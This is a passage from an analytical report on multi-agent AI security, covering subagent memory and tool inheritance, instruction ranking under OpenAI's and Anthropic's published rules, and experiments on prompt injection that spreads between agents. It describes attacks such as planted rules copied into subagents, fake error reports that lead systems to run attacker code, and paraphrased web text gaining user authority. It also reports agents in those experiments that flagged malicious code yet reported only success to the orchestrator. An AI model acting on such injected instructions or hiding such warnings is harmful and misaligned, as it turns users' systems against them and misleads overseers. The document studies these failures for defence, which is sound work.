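Their model describes a tree in which each subagent has one parent and a role. A subagent can inherit all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. "Memory" here covers the conversation as well as saved notes. If *m(a)* is the parent's memory and *m(b)* is the child's, a secure system should satisfy:

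- full inheritance: m(b) ⊆ m(a)
- partial inheritance: m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b), where σ(a, b) is the part the parent selected
- no inheritance: m(b) is empty

A separate rule covers tools and other resources: Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)), where ρ(b) is the child's role and τ lists what that role may use. For example, a subagent created to tell jokes shouldn't be able to run programs. Under the model, an agent can also stop another agent only if it is that agent's direct parent or the main agent.

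The study examined three open-source frameworks: OpenClaw (a popular personal agent), Hermes and Agent Zero. It tested OpenClaw most closely, using mostly default settings but with command-line access turned on. OpenClaw could pass a parent's full conversation and login profiles to a subagent. By default, the subagent received every tool except four for managing sessions. Like Claude Code's filters, this rule removed session controls but left shell commands available.

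To test memory, Cai and colleagues gave the main agent a rule to read a certain file and report its contents whenever a keyword appeared, then had it start a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they used the keyword with the subagent, it read the file and reported the contents, although nobody had given it the rule directly. An instruction planted in place of this harmless rule would reach every agent below the main one if each new agent received a full copy of its parent's memory.

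The subagent followed a copied rule and read the current file, so it reported new text that the researchers had added. They call this inheritance "live" for that reason, but they also describe the subagent's memory as a snapshot that doesn't change when the parent's does. Removing a planted instruction from the parent therefore leaves copies in subagents that have already started.

Other tests showed the effects of weak access control. A subagent whose task did not involve running programs ran a disguised one and set it to run again after a restart. Another subagent stopped a sibling's work when told to. In a test of shared files, the main agent recorded a file as safe while a subagent was overwriting it, and the outdated record remained. Ordinary programs that share files can have the same fault. In several of these tests, the researchers instructed the subagent directly, so the results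 show that OpenClaw had no check to block the action, but not how often text on a web page would cause it.

The tests also worked with models from five other vendors, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2. Cai and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses come from the framework and that changing the model doesn't fix them. This conclusion is convincing for memory, because the framework copies the text before the model can intervene. It is less certain for the harmful actions, because a model can refuse them and the study gives no success rates that would show differences between models.

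Hermes and Agent Zero were less exposed. They start each subagent from a task-specific prompt, so it receives only what its parent includes. They also lack OpenClaw's long-running subagents, so a subagent has no long-running sibling to stop. But neither framework enforces a list of allowed tools for each role. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results mostly to missing features rather than deliberate security, so new features could bring the same problems.

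The study did not examine OpenAI's or Anthropic's products, but its three kinds of inheritance fit them fairly well. In Claude Code, a fork has full inheritance and an ordinary subagent has partial inheritance. In the Responses API, the parent chooses how much each subagent inherits. Under the study's model, full inheritance breaks the rule only if the subagent was supposed to receive less, so a designer has to decide what each task needs before anyone can call the result a violation.

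### Proposed remedies

Cai and colleagues propose a registry that records each subagent's permissions when the subagent starts. Nobody can change the record afterwards, and software outside the model checks every tool call against it. A parent cannot give a child access that the parent lacks. This would contain a subagent that becomes compromised later, but it offers less protection if the orchestrator is compromised from the start, because an orchestrator with broad access could register a child with equally broad access. Someone also has to decide which tools each role needs, which is difficult when a model invents the roles during a run.

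For memory, the study's proposed method would divide the parent's text into labelled segments and copy only those that the subagent's role allows. In the joke-telling test, the keyword rule would carry a label that keeps it with the main agent. The method depends on accurate labels, a problem the study leaves for future work. It also can't help when the planted text is in a segment that the subagent needs for its task.

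The last proposal is a shared log of changes, which records when a parent withdraws a piece of information. Each child checks the log before using its copy. Someone still has to notice the bad text first. A model might also ignore the log, so the researchers suggest a stronger version in which the framework itself rejects actions based on outdated information. They explain how each remedy would have stopped their attacks, but they don't report measurements of the remedies in use.

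### Why subagents need access

A subagent with no tools, credentials or files would be safe but could do little useful work. In an example from Anthropic, a lead agent investigates a software failure while its subagents search the deployment history, error logs, metrics and support tickets in parallel. The subagents need access to those systems, and a shared filesystem lets them use each other's findings without passing every document through the lead agent.

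Sharing credentials also saves work. A company that serves thousands of users can attach one vault to each user's session, which keeps a record of whose authority the agents are using. Separate credentials for every subagent would be safer, but the company would have to create them for agents that may last only a few minutes and whose roles it can't predict.

Context is harder to divide than tools. A web research subagent fairly clearly doesn't need to send email, but it is much less clear which parts of a long conversation it needs to understand its task. If the parent passes on too little, the subagent may return a useless answer or spend its time finding information the parent already had.

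Giving a subagent less context can also make it less safe. Suppose a user tells the main agent not to touch the company's live database. A fork has that instruction in its history, but a fresh subagent has it only if the main agent repeats it or the subagent loads a project file that contains it. A permission check that blocks access to the database would protect it in both cases.

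## How delegation changes the authority of an instruction

A subagent's tools and credentials determine what it can do, but it acts only when some text prompts it to. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to rank text by its source, so that a user's request counts for more than a sentence on a web page. The rank a model gives a piece of text is that text's instruction level. Delegation can raise this level, because one agent may include words it read on a web page in the task it gives the next agent.

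### How models rank instructions

Parts of a model's prompt can conflict. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot never to offer discounts, a customer asks for one, and a product page contains a hidden sentence telling AI models to approve every refund. The model needs a way to decide which to follow.

A ranking called the chain of command is at the core of OpenAI's rules for its models, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The rules themselves are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). In the October 2025 version, the levels were, from highest to lowest:

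1. Root: rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override in a conversation
2. System: rules and messages from OpenAI
3. Developer: instructions from the customer who builds an application
4. User: instructions from the person using it
5. Guideline: default behaviour that context can override
6. No authority: the model's own earlier messages, tool outputs, and quoted or untrusted text

A higher level overrides a lower one, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. The shop is the developer and the customer is a user, so the chatbot should refuse the discount. The sentence on the product page should have no effect.

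Tool output ranks last because anyone might have written it. OpenAI lists "malicious instructions hidden in a website" as something that could lead a model to pursue the wrong objective. But tool output can gain authority if a higher-level instruction grants it. A user who asks an agent to follow the installation guide on a website wants it to act on the guide's instructions. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Agents would be much less useful without this exception, but it requires the model to judge how far the user's permission extends.

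OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly on other matters such as teenage users, and again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the latest version is organised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes an updated chain of command and new guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the latest version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The broad ranking has therefore probably survived, though details may have changed.

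Anthropic relies less on fixed levels and more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., January 2026) uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic, operators (the customers who build on its platform) and users. Claude should treat an operator roughly like a trusted manager, and a user roughly like a trusted adult member of the public. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but decide what to do based on its principals' guidance.

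Both companies describe intended behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI still warns in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec that its production models don't fully reflect the document, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

### Published rules on messages from other agents

Under Anthropic's constitution, an orchestrator acts "as an operator and/or user for each of the Claude subagents", so its instructions to them carry that authority. Whatever the subagents return is a conversational input and has no authority over the orchestrator.

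A subagent should give its orchestrator the same benefit of the doubt that Claude should give an operator. Claude should generally follow an operator's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one, though it should be warier when the potential harm is greater. A subagent that demanded a justification for every step would be of little use. But an attacker who can influence the orchestrator's instructions also gets this benefit of the doubt.

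The constitution has a different rule for an agent that represents someone else, such as one negotiating for the other side in a sale. Claude should be courteous to such an agent if the agent is courteous too, but doesn't have to follow its instructions and can treat it with suspicion if it behaves badly. Teammates in a Claude Code team don't quite fit either description, because they work for the same user but didn't start each other. A request from a teammate seems closest to a message from an agent that is not a principal, although both agents have the same lead. Anthropic acknowledges that roles can be ambiguous in systems with several models and expects to publish more detailed guidance.

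The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec defines five message roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. None is for another agent. An orchestrator's instructions to a subagent are assistant messages in its own conversation, where they have no authority. If they still had none when they reached the subagent, it would have no task to follow. If they arrive as user messages, they have the same authority as a person's request.

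The user role is defined as covering input from end users, but also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". The application sets the role, so a web page cannot give its own text a higher level of authority. However, the role shows only how the text reached the model, and someone other than the user may have written it.

As of November 2026, the instructions that the Responses API adds included no guidance for agents on trusting one another, so it is unclear how a delegated task should rank against the customer's own instructions.

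### How untrusted text can gain authority

The argument that delegation can raise the authority of untrusted text has four premises:

1. An orchestrator writes a subagent's task partly from material it has read.
2. The subagent receives the task as a request from its user.
3. The task usually has no record of which parts came from which source.
4. Models give a user's request more weight than text from a tool.

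If all four are true, a stranger's words can gain a user's authority by passing through an orchestrator.

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to update a software project, and the orchestrator reads a web page on which a stranger has written that such projects need a certain add-on. In the orchestrator's conversation, this claim is tool output. The orchestrator then asks a subagent to install the add-on, without mentioning that a stranger suggested it. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the stranger's words would have had no authority of their own if the orchestrator had quoted them, but paraphrasing them turned them into an ordinary instruction.

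When an orchestrator passes on a third party's instruction with the user's authority, it becomes a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story, even though no permission check has failed.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because an orchestrator often investigates a problem to write better tasks. The best evidence for the second comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier (here, a model that decides whether an action is safe) approves or blocks actions in place of a person. Anthropic's account dates from when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the classifier, so details may have changed.

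Delegation can make an agent's choice look like the user's request, both to the subagent and to the classifier that supervises it. The classifier evaluates an action partly by what the user asked for, and treats anything an agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This method fails inside a subagent, where "the orchestrator's instruction is the user message, so tasks look fully authorized." Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the subagent starts, while the task is still recognisable as an agent's choice.

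The third premise concerns provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from. Anthropic's classifier does not receive tool results, because hostile text could enter through them. So if an agent acts on a numbered computing job that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the number in a search or invented it. A fresh subagent that receives only the number has the same problem, because it normally can't read the earlier conversation.

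Text can also gain authority in this way without an attacker. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched for jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. If the agent had delegated the deletion, the subagent would have received an order to delete a specific job, with no sign that the agent had guessed which one.

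Attackers could also exploit follow-up tasks. An orchestrator might write a careful first task, read a hostile web page, and then send the same subagent new instructions. If both messages have user authority, OpenAI's 2025 rule gives priority to the later one, so the follow-up could remove a restriction set in the first. People need this rule so they can change their minds, but a subagent may be unable to tell whether an instruction changed because the user changed their mind or because a web page influenced the orchestrator.

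A restriction is harder to override when it is in a higher-ranking instruction. In Claude Code, a custom subagent's definition supplies its system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above its task. A developer can use this prompt to forbid certain actions, and a subagent that ranks instructions as intended will not take those actions even if the orchestrator's task calls for them. But Claude can write these definitions at a user's request, so a model may have written both the system prompt and the task.

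Researchers reported in August 2026 that they had found this kind of escalation in widely used harnesses.

### What can go wrong with a subagent's report

Under the constitution, a subagent's report has no authority over the orchestrator. If models followed this rule perfectly, a hostile instruction in a report would have no more force than one in an email. The report could still do harm, because the orchestrator delegated the work in order to use the result.

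A subagent can receive a harmless task and then read a hostile page while doing it. Checking the original task would not reveal this, so Anthropic's classifier also reviews the subagent's actions before the report goes back to the orchestrator. If the classifier finds a problem, the orchestrator still receives the report, with a warning attached.

The constitution encourages Claude to adjust its trust to the source. Claude can reasonably rely on a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of an unreliable website. This is difficult to apply to a subagent's report, which comes from a capable model but may repeat claims from an unreliable website. The orchestrator might trust the report because the subagent is usually competent, even though that competence doesn't make the website's claims true.

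A subagent can also falsely report that the user approved something. Anthropic hides agents' prose from its classifier for a similar reason. An agent might write that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, and the classifier might accept this. An orchestrator can't ignore its subagents' prose, because that prose is the report it asked for.

The orchestrator can often check such a claim against the user's messages in its own conversation. This works less well if the user can talk to several agents. In a Claude Code team, the user can message any teammate directly, so a genuine approval may not appear in the lead's conversation. If the lead rejects every reported approval it can't find there, it will sometimes disregard the user's wishes, but if it accepts them all, it may act on a false one that came from a web page.

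Confusion about who "the user" is could produce a false claim of approval without any deception. A subagent may regard the orchestrator as its user. If the orchestrator guesses that the person wants some files deleted and tells a subagent to delete them, the subagent could accurately report that it did so because the user asked. The orchestrator could then take this report as evidence that the person had asked.

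Claude's constitution says that Claude should be wary of giving more than user-level trust to unverified text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator. Claude can be less wary if the text asks for more caution, since it would follow such a request from a user anyway. The same approach would make sense for reports to an orchestrator. The orchestrator could accept an unverified claim that the user wants it to stop, because stopping by mistake would usually only waste time, but it should verify a claim that the user wants it to go ahead with something risky.

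### Can the orchestrator filter out hostile text?

The argument would matter less if orchestrators reliably removed hostile text before delegating. They have a good opportunity to do so, because a fresh subagent receives only what its parent writes and some standard material from the harness. The orchestrator may reduce a page of several thousand words to a fifty-word task. It can also see the user's request, so it is well placed to notice text unrelated to that request.

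The agent that filters the page is also the one that read it. If the page misled the agent, the same error will affect the task it writes. The agent also can't leave out everything it read, because subagents need details such as names, addresses and version numbers. A false detail can look exactly like a true one, so the agent may pass it on.

Some handoffs skip the filter, such as those to a Claude Code fork or to a Responses API subagent that receives its parent's full context. This exposes the new agent to more hostile text but may preserve more information about where that text came from. A fork reuses its parent's prompt, so a web page in the conversation presumably still appears as tool output, which has the lowest level of authority. A fresh subagent sees less of the page, but what it sees is in the orchestrator's words and has a user's authority.

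### Can trained models reject instructions that don't fit?

If a subagent comparing two software packages finds an instruction on a page to email a customer list to a stranger, the instruction clearly has nothing to do with the task, and training can teach a model to notice this. A subagent may also question the task itself, since Anthropic wants Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases. OpenAI's 2025 rules similarly allow a model to set aside an instruction it suspects is a mistake.

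This defence works only if the subagent's context shows what the user wanted. Once hostile text has shaped the task, following the task means doing what the attacker wants. The subagent told to install an add-on would have nothing in its context that conflicted with that order. Training is therefore likely to help more against conspicuous instructions than against ones an ordinary user might give.

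It is hard to judge what a user has authorised, even from the user's own messages. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't clearly authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. A fresh subagent may see only the orchestrator's version of the request, which would give it less evidence than the classifier had.

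In its October 2026 revision, OpenAI aims for models that understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover. A subagent with better judgement might ask why a routine update needs an unfamiliar add-on. But it would have to infer the user's intentions from context, much of which the orchestrator may have written.

### Can labels restore the missing information?

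An orchestrator could label each part of a task by its source. OpenAI's 2025 rules already support a simple form of this, because they give quoted text and text marked as untrusted no authority by default. The orchestrator could state the user's request in plain text and put the web page material in a marked block. The subagent could then use the block as information without following any instructions in it.

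A label that identifies only the sender is not enough to establish an instruction's authority. In the Responses API, the label shows that a subagent's task came from `/root`, but not that `/root` took one sentence from the user and the next from a stranger's web page.

Labels for the original sources are harder to produce. If the orchestrator adds them, it may label a hostile idea as the user's wish, or lose the label when it paraphrases. Separate software can reliably mark a passage that the orchestrator copies word for word, but can't easily determine which words in a new sentence were influenced by a page. It could mark everything the orchestrator writes after reading the page as untrusted, but then most tasks would be untrusted, and a subagent that gave untrusted text no authority would not carry them out.

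The subagent also has to follow the labels, and David C doubts that training can guarantee that it will. A label protects more reliably if a program outside the model reads it and blocks certain actions, such as a payment to an account number that came from a web page.

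## What experiments show about injection across agents

Text from an untrusted source can gain authority when one agent passes it to another, but only experiments can show how often an attacker could exploit this. Delegation might make a prompt injection more likely to succeed, more damaging if it does, or both.

Researchers have attacked several multi-agent systems, some with very high success rates. None of the three main studies below ran the same attacks on a single agent with the same tools, so their figures are much better evidence of how vulnerable those particular systems were than of how much delegation contributed.

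### Early attacks on open-source frameworks

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked the messages that agents use to coordinate. Besides the material the orchestrator asked for, a subagent's report can contain status information, such as a notice that a file would not open, which the orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. In the experiments, a web page or file contained text that imitated an error report. The subagent that read it passed on the false error, and the system ran the attacker's code to try to fix the problem.

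The researchers tested three open-source frameworks. They ran AutoGen with three ways of choosing the next agent, and Crew AI and MetaGPT with one each. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though the Gemini models did not work with Crew AI. Each pairing of a system and a model had 60 runs, ten for each combination of three versions of the false error and two wordings of the user's request. An attack counted as successful if the system tried to run code that would give the attacker remote control of the computer.

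Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45% to 64% for the web attack, depending on the system. For the three AutoGen setups, they give averages of 58%, 64% and 58%, but their web results for individual models average 67%, 70% and 77%. The reported figures match the averages of the local-file results, so the paper seems to have swapped the two sets. If so, the 45% to 64% range understates how well the web attack worked.

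The researchers compared this with two other attacks on the same systems. Three known templates for indirect prompt injection had success rates of 0% to 1%. Direct requests from the user to run the harmful code succeeded up to half the time, but almost entirely with the Gemini models. GPT-4o never ran the code when a user asked for it, but did so in 58% to 90% of runs when the request was disguised as an error. A model's record of refusing harmful requests therefore doesn't reliably predict how a system built on it will behave.

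The attack worked at least as well in the AutoGen setup where agents take turns in a fixed order, so it does not depend on the orchestrator's freedom to choose the next agent. The false error may have worked mainly because models tend to keep working around errors, which a single agent would also do.

Some runs show a problem that depends on having several agents. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run the code. In an AutoGen run, one agent refused to write harmful code, another wrote it with a note not to execute it, and a third executed it. Each time, at least one agent had noticed the danger, but the agent that made the decision either didn't receive the warning or didn't heed it.

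Attacks stole data less often than they ran code. Triedman and colleagues suggest this is because theft took more steps. Of the three frameworks, only Crew AI could draw on stored information about the user. In Crew AI, attacks from a web page obtained and sent out personal data in 3% to 27% of runs, depending on the models, and attacks from a local file succeeded in 23% to 65%.

The Trail of Bits demonstrations of July 2025 followed up on this work. Both projects concern customer-written systems, and the 2025 success rates come from models several generations old. The projects established that this route of attack exists, but their results can't be used to estimate how likely it is to work in a current product.

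### A six-agent test with four defences

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a wider range of attacks on one system for analysing financial documents, then added defences. An orchestrator directed five specialist agents, which retrieved company filings, ran calculations, analysed the results, checked them against regulations and wrote the output. Every agent had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

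The study covers 14 kinds of attack in four categories:

- direct injection through the user's input (three kinds)
- indirect injection through the outputs of tools, including retrieved documents (four kinds)
- injection through messages between agents (four kinds)
- manipulation of how the orchestrator assigns work, combines results or ends a task (three kinds)

Paul and Nandy wrote 50 test attacks of each kind, 700 in all, and ran them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They counted an attack as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope, even if this did not harm the user. They report only the highest success rate among the three models.

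Attacks through tool outputs succeeded most often, at 43%. This figure is the average for four kinds of attack, each tried 50 times on the model most vulnerable to it. Any single model would have had the same rate or a lower one, perhaps much lower, on the same attacks. The researchers had also rewritten attacks that failed in early rounds. The study found that four of the six agents (67%) were vulnerable.

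The study's highest success rate was for attacks through poisoned documents or tool results, which would also threaten a single agent working without delegation. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded less often, at 31%, but a filter that checks only what enters the system from outside would not inspect those messages.

Paul and Nandy then tested four defences, separately and together:

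- **Signed messages:** each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents contributed to it.
- **Boundary checks:** software checks the format and length of everything that enters or leaves an agent, and a classifier looks for instructions hidden in data.
- **Tools limited by role:** software outside the model blocks any tool that an agent's role doesn't include.
- **Traffic monitoring:** a separate agent looks for unusual patterns in who sends messages to whom.

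| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Traffic monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

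Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together reduced the overall success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. The first figure is consistent with the 14 individual rates, which average 31.1%. The second does not match the table, where the bottom row averages 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks in each category. Either figure would be a large improvement.

Two results in the table are harder to explain. A signature shows which agent sent a message, but an agent misled by a hostile web page will still sign its report, so it is unclear why signing stopped so many attacks of this kind. The record of contributors may explain much of the effect, but the study doesn't test it separately from the signature. The boundary checks inspected messages between agents, but on their own they didn't reduce the success rate of attacks through those messages, which stayed at 31%.

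In the tests, limiting tools by role stopped every attempt by an agent to use a tool outside its role. But attacks through tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time, presumably because a deceived agent can misuse its permitted tools or put false information in its output.

The comparison also favours the new defences, because Paul and Nandy adapted their attacks to get past the standing instructions but did not adapt them again to get past those defences. A real attacker would try to do so. Paul and Nandy acknowledge this, and cite a review of 78 studies in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

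The defences added 225 milliseconds, or about 5%, to a workflow with 15 messages between agents. False alarms could be a bigger drawback, because the classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless material. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages, about 30% of harmless runs would have at least one false alarm.

These results all come from one system with fixed roles, which did one kind of work and ran on models from 2024. The fixed roles matter most, because two of the defences relied on a list of roles and a normal pattern of traffic, which engineers can't specify in advance when a model invents its subagents. The 4.2% figure is therefore better evidence about customer-written systems than about a swarm that a model has just designed.

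### How labels affect an orchestrator's trust

The harness may label each subagent with the model it runs on, and the orchestrator can use this label to decide which subagents to trust. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied what happens when these labels are false.

Each test in the TrustFork benchmark has an orchestrator and four subagents, one of which is compromised from the start. That subagent secretly has a risky goal, such as following an instruction planted on a web page, while the other three work for the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it has to authorise a subagent to make each change. Labels can show a subagent's model, its tier (a developer's strongest model or a cheaper one), or whether it belongs to the same model family as the orchestrator. These labels may be true, false or hidden.

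Mao and colleagues built 1,890 tasks from 30 scenarios. They tested 16 combinations of model and harness, using eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and three harnesses. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 met the study's requirements. Another language model judged the results and agreed fairly well with experts on a sample of 96 runs.

When the labels correctly showed which subagents shared the orchestrator's family, the orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks. When the labels were reversed, it did so in 74.6%. The risky subagent's response determined the action taken in 18.1% of tasks with correct labels and 25.3% with reversed ones, so most of the additional risky responses did not lead to additional risky actions.

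Some of the difference may come from the subagents' models rather than the labels. The study used four mixes of models as subagents but did not test every mix with every type of label, and in its worked examples the mix changes along with the label. A cheaper model might behave differently from the one it replaced, regardless of its label.

In the study by Mao and colleagues, orchestrators acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where another subagent had contradicted it. There were fairly few such cases. In 760 runs, less than 3% of all valid runs, the risky subagent kept its influence after being contradicted. The 72.0% is also a simple average across the 16 combinations, so a combination with few such cases counts as much as one with many.

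The rate varied widely between models. In the OpenCode harness, it was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.0% for Kimi K3, although Kimi K3 had the lowest score for harm at the end of a run. An orchestrator can apparently do little damage overall and still handle disagreement badly.

Consulting more subagents helped only partly. Among tasks where at least one subagent gave an unsafe response, consulting all four reduced the share in which the orchestrator adopted the unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share in which the risk spread further fell by only about five percentage points. The extra responses often supported the unsafe advice instead of contradicting it.

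Timing made a larger difference. If the orchestrator reversed its decision before the first action, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

Mao and colleagues tried three remedies with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements across the three harnesses but slightly worsened the final harm score in two harnesses. Proving that the labels were genuine worsened final harm in all three, perhaps because it gave the orchestrator more reason to rely on them. Requiring a check before any change to the files reduced final harm only slightly in OpenCode and increased it in the other two harnesses. The check also raised the time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

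False model labels pose a greater risk where a customer combines models from several developers. In OpenAI's Responses API, as of November 2026, every agent in a tree uses the same model, so such a label would give the orchestrator no information. But the findings about contradiction and timing could apply to any orchestrator that has to choose between conflicting reports.

### OpenAI's scores for its own models

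The developers' own tests show far lower rates of successful injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of direct and indirect prompt injection attacks that the model resists when the attacker is GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI introduced these tests with the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published a month later on 7 October, covers the models that paying and free ChatGPT customers use. A Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives OpenAI's figures as 99.99% and 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, and 99.79% and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the previous generation's results. The table converts all of these to attack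 success rates.

| Model | Date of results | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | about 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | not given | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | 0.21% | 4.20% |

Indirect attacks, which matter most for agents that read web pages and files, succeeded more often than direct ones wherever both figures are available. They succeeded nearly 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra, so a customer who gives research work to a cheaper model may be exposing a more vulnerable model to hostile text. GPT-6 Luna scored worse than GPT-5.6 Luna, though OpenAI cautions that scores from different system cards may not be directly comparable. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, with a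 system card dated 17 November 2026.

These scores also depend on the attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections generated by GPT-Red, which made the model highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks, and continued this approach when training GPT-6 Astra. A model may resist the attacker used in its training better than it resists other attackers.

Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. An estimated 8.5% of attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% rate is much higher than GPT-Red's 0.21%, partly because an attacker who can try 15 times needs to succeed only once. Someone who can plant text on many pages has roughly the same advantage.

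OpenAI describes both sets of tests as attacks on an agent that reads hostile content, and mentions no subagents. A high score therefore suggests that a subagent will usually resist an instruction it finds on a web page. It doesn't show how an orchestrator will treat a report from a subagent that followed such an instruction, or how a subagent will treat a task that hostile text has already influenced.

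The system card includes an experiment on messages from other agents. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task on a computer with no internet connection but with a simulated message board. The board contained instructions to misbehave, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol interacted with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra interacted with it in 27% and never followed them. This is encouraging, but the messages came from unfamiliar agents, and an agent would have more reason to obey its own orchestrator.

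OpenAI acknowledges that none of its measurements of communication between agents covers agents that work for the same user in the same Codex harness, which it calls "a behavior we noticed in internal testing". Built-in orchestration deliberately puts agents in this situation.

### The missing comparison with a single agent

To find out whether delegation makes injection more likely to succeed, researchers would need to give a single agent and a multi-agent system the same model, tools, tasks and hostile pages, then count how often each did what the attacker wanted. They would also have to let the attacker adapt to each design, because a false status report that misleads an orchestrator might fail against an agent that opened the file itself.

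Triedman and colleagues ran their other attacks on the same multi-agent systems, so those results show differences between methods of attack, not between designs. Mao and colleagues compare labels, harnesses and orchestrators, but always with four subagents. Paul and Nandy quote an earlier benchmark by Zhan and colleagues (2024), in which a single GPT-4 agent was vulnerable to 24% of 1,054 indirect injections. Their own figure for tool outputs is 43%, but delegation may not explain the difference, because the two tests used different models and attacks, and the 43% takes the worst of three models each time.

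Ordinary prompt injections failed in the 2025 experiments. The separation between agents may have stopped the hostile instructions from spreading, or the models may have recognised the well-known injection templates, as a single agent might have done.

### Do separate contexts contain an attack?

There is a good argument that delegation can make an attack less likely to succeed. If the subagent that reads the web can't send email, as in the safer version of the supplier example, an attacker has to mislead both the subagent and the orchestrator. If the chance of misleading the subagent is *p* and the chance of then misleading the orchestrator is *q*, the attack succeeds with probability *p* × *q*, which is lower than *p* unless the orchestrator accepts every report.

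The six-agent test gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. Poisoned documents misled the retrieval agent in 48% of attempts, and poisoned responses from one agent misled another in 36%. If the second test began with an agent that was already compromised, as its description suggests, and if the two failures were independent, both would happen in about 17% of attempts. The true figure could be higher, because the same text may mislead two copies of the same model.

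TrustFork offers more direct evidence that a bad subagent doesn't always control what the system does. One subagent had a risky goal from the start, but its response determined the action in only about 20% to 22% of tasks, depending on the harness. Evidently, the other subagents and the orchestrator's own judgement often stopped it, or the orchestrator never gave it the decisive part of the work.

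This protection depends on the root and its subagents having separate tools. Where they share tools, as in the Responses API, a deceived researcher could send the email directly, and *q* would no longer matter.

Delegation can also expose a system to more hostile text. Indirect attacks succeed against GPT-6 Sol 2.87% of the time. At that rate, if 20 subagents each read one hostile page, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.9713²⁰, or about 44%, assuming the outcomes are independent. A single agent that read the same 20 pages would face about the same risk, but people use subagents largely to read more than one agent could, and each additional page gives an attacker another chance.

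Giving agents separate contexts can block warnings as well as attacks. The coding agents in Crew AI recognised malicious code, but their warnings never reached the orchestrator. In TrustFork, when the harness had started every subagent the orchestrator requested, a safer response was visible to the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks in OpenCode but only 20.0% in OpenClaw. OpenClaw also had the highest rate of risk spreading, at 34.1% compared with 26.4%. The harnesses ran different sets of models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

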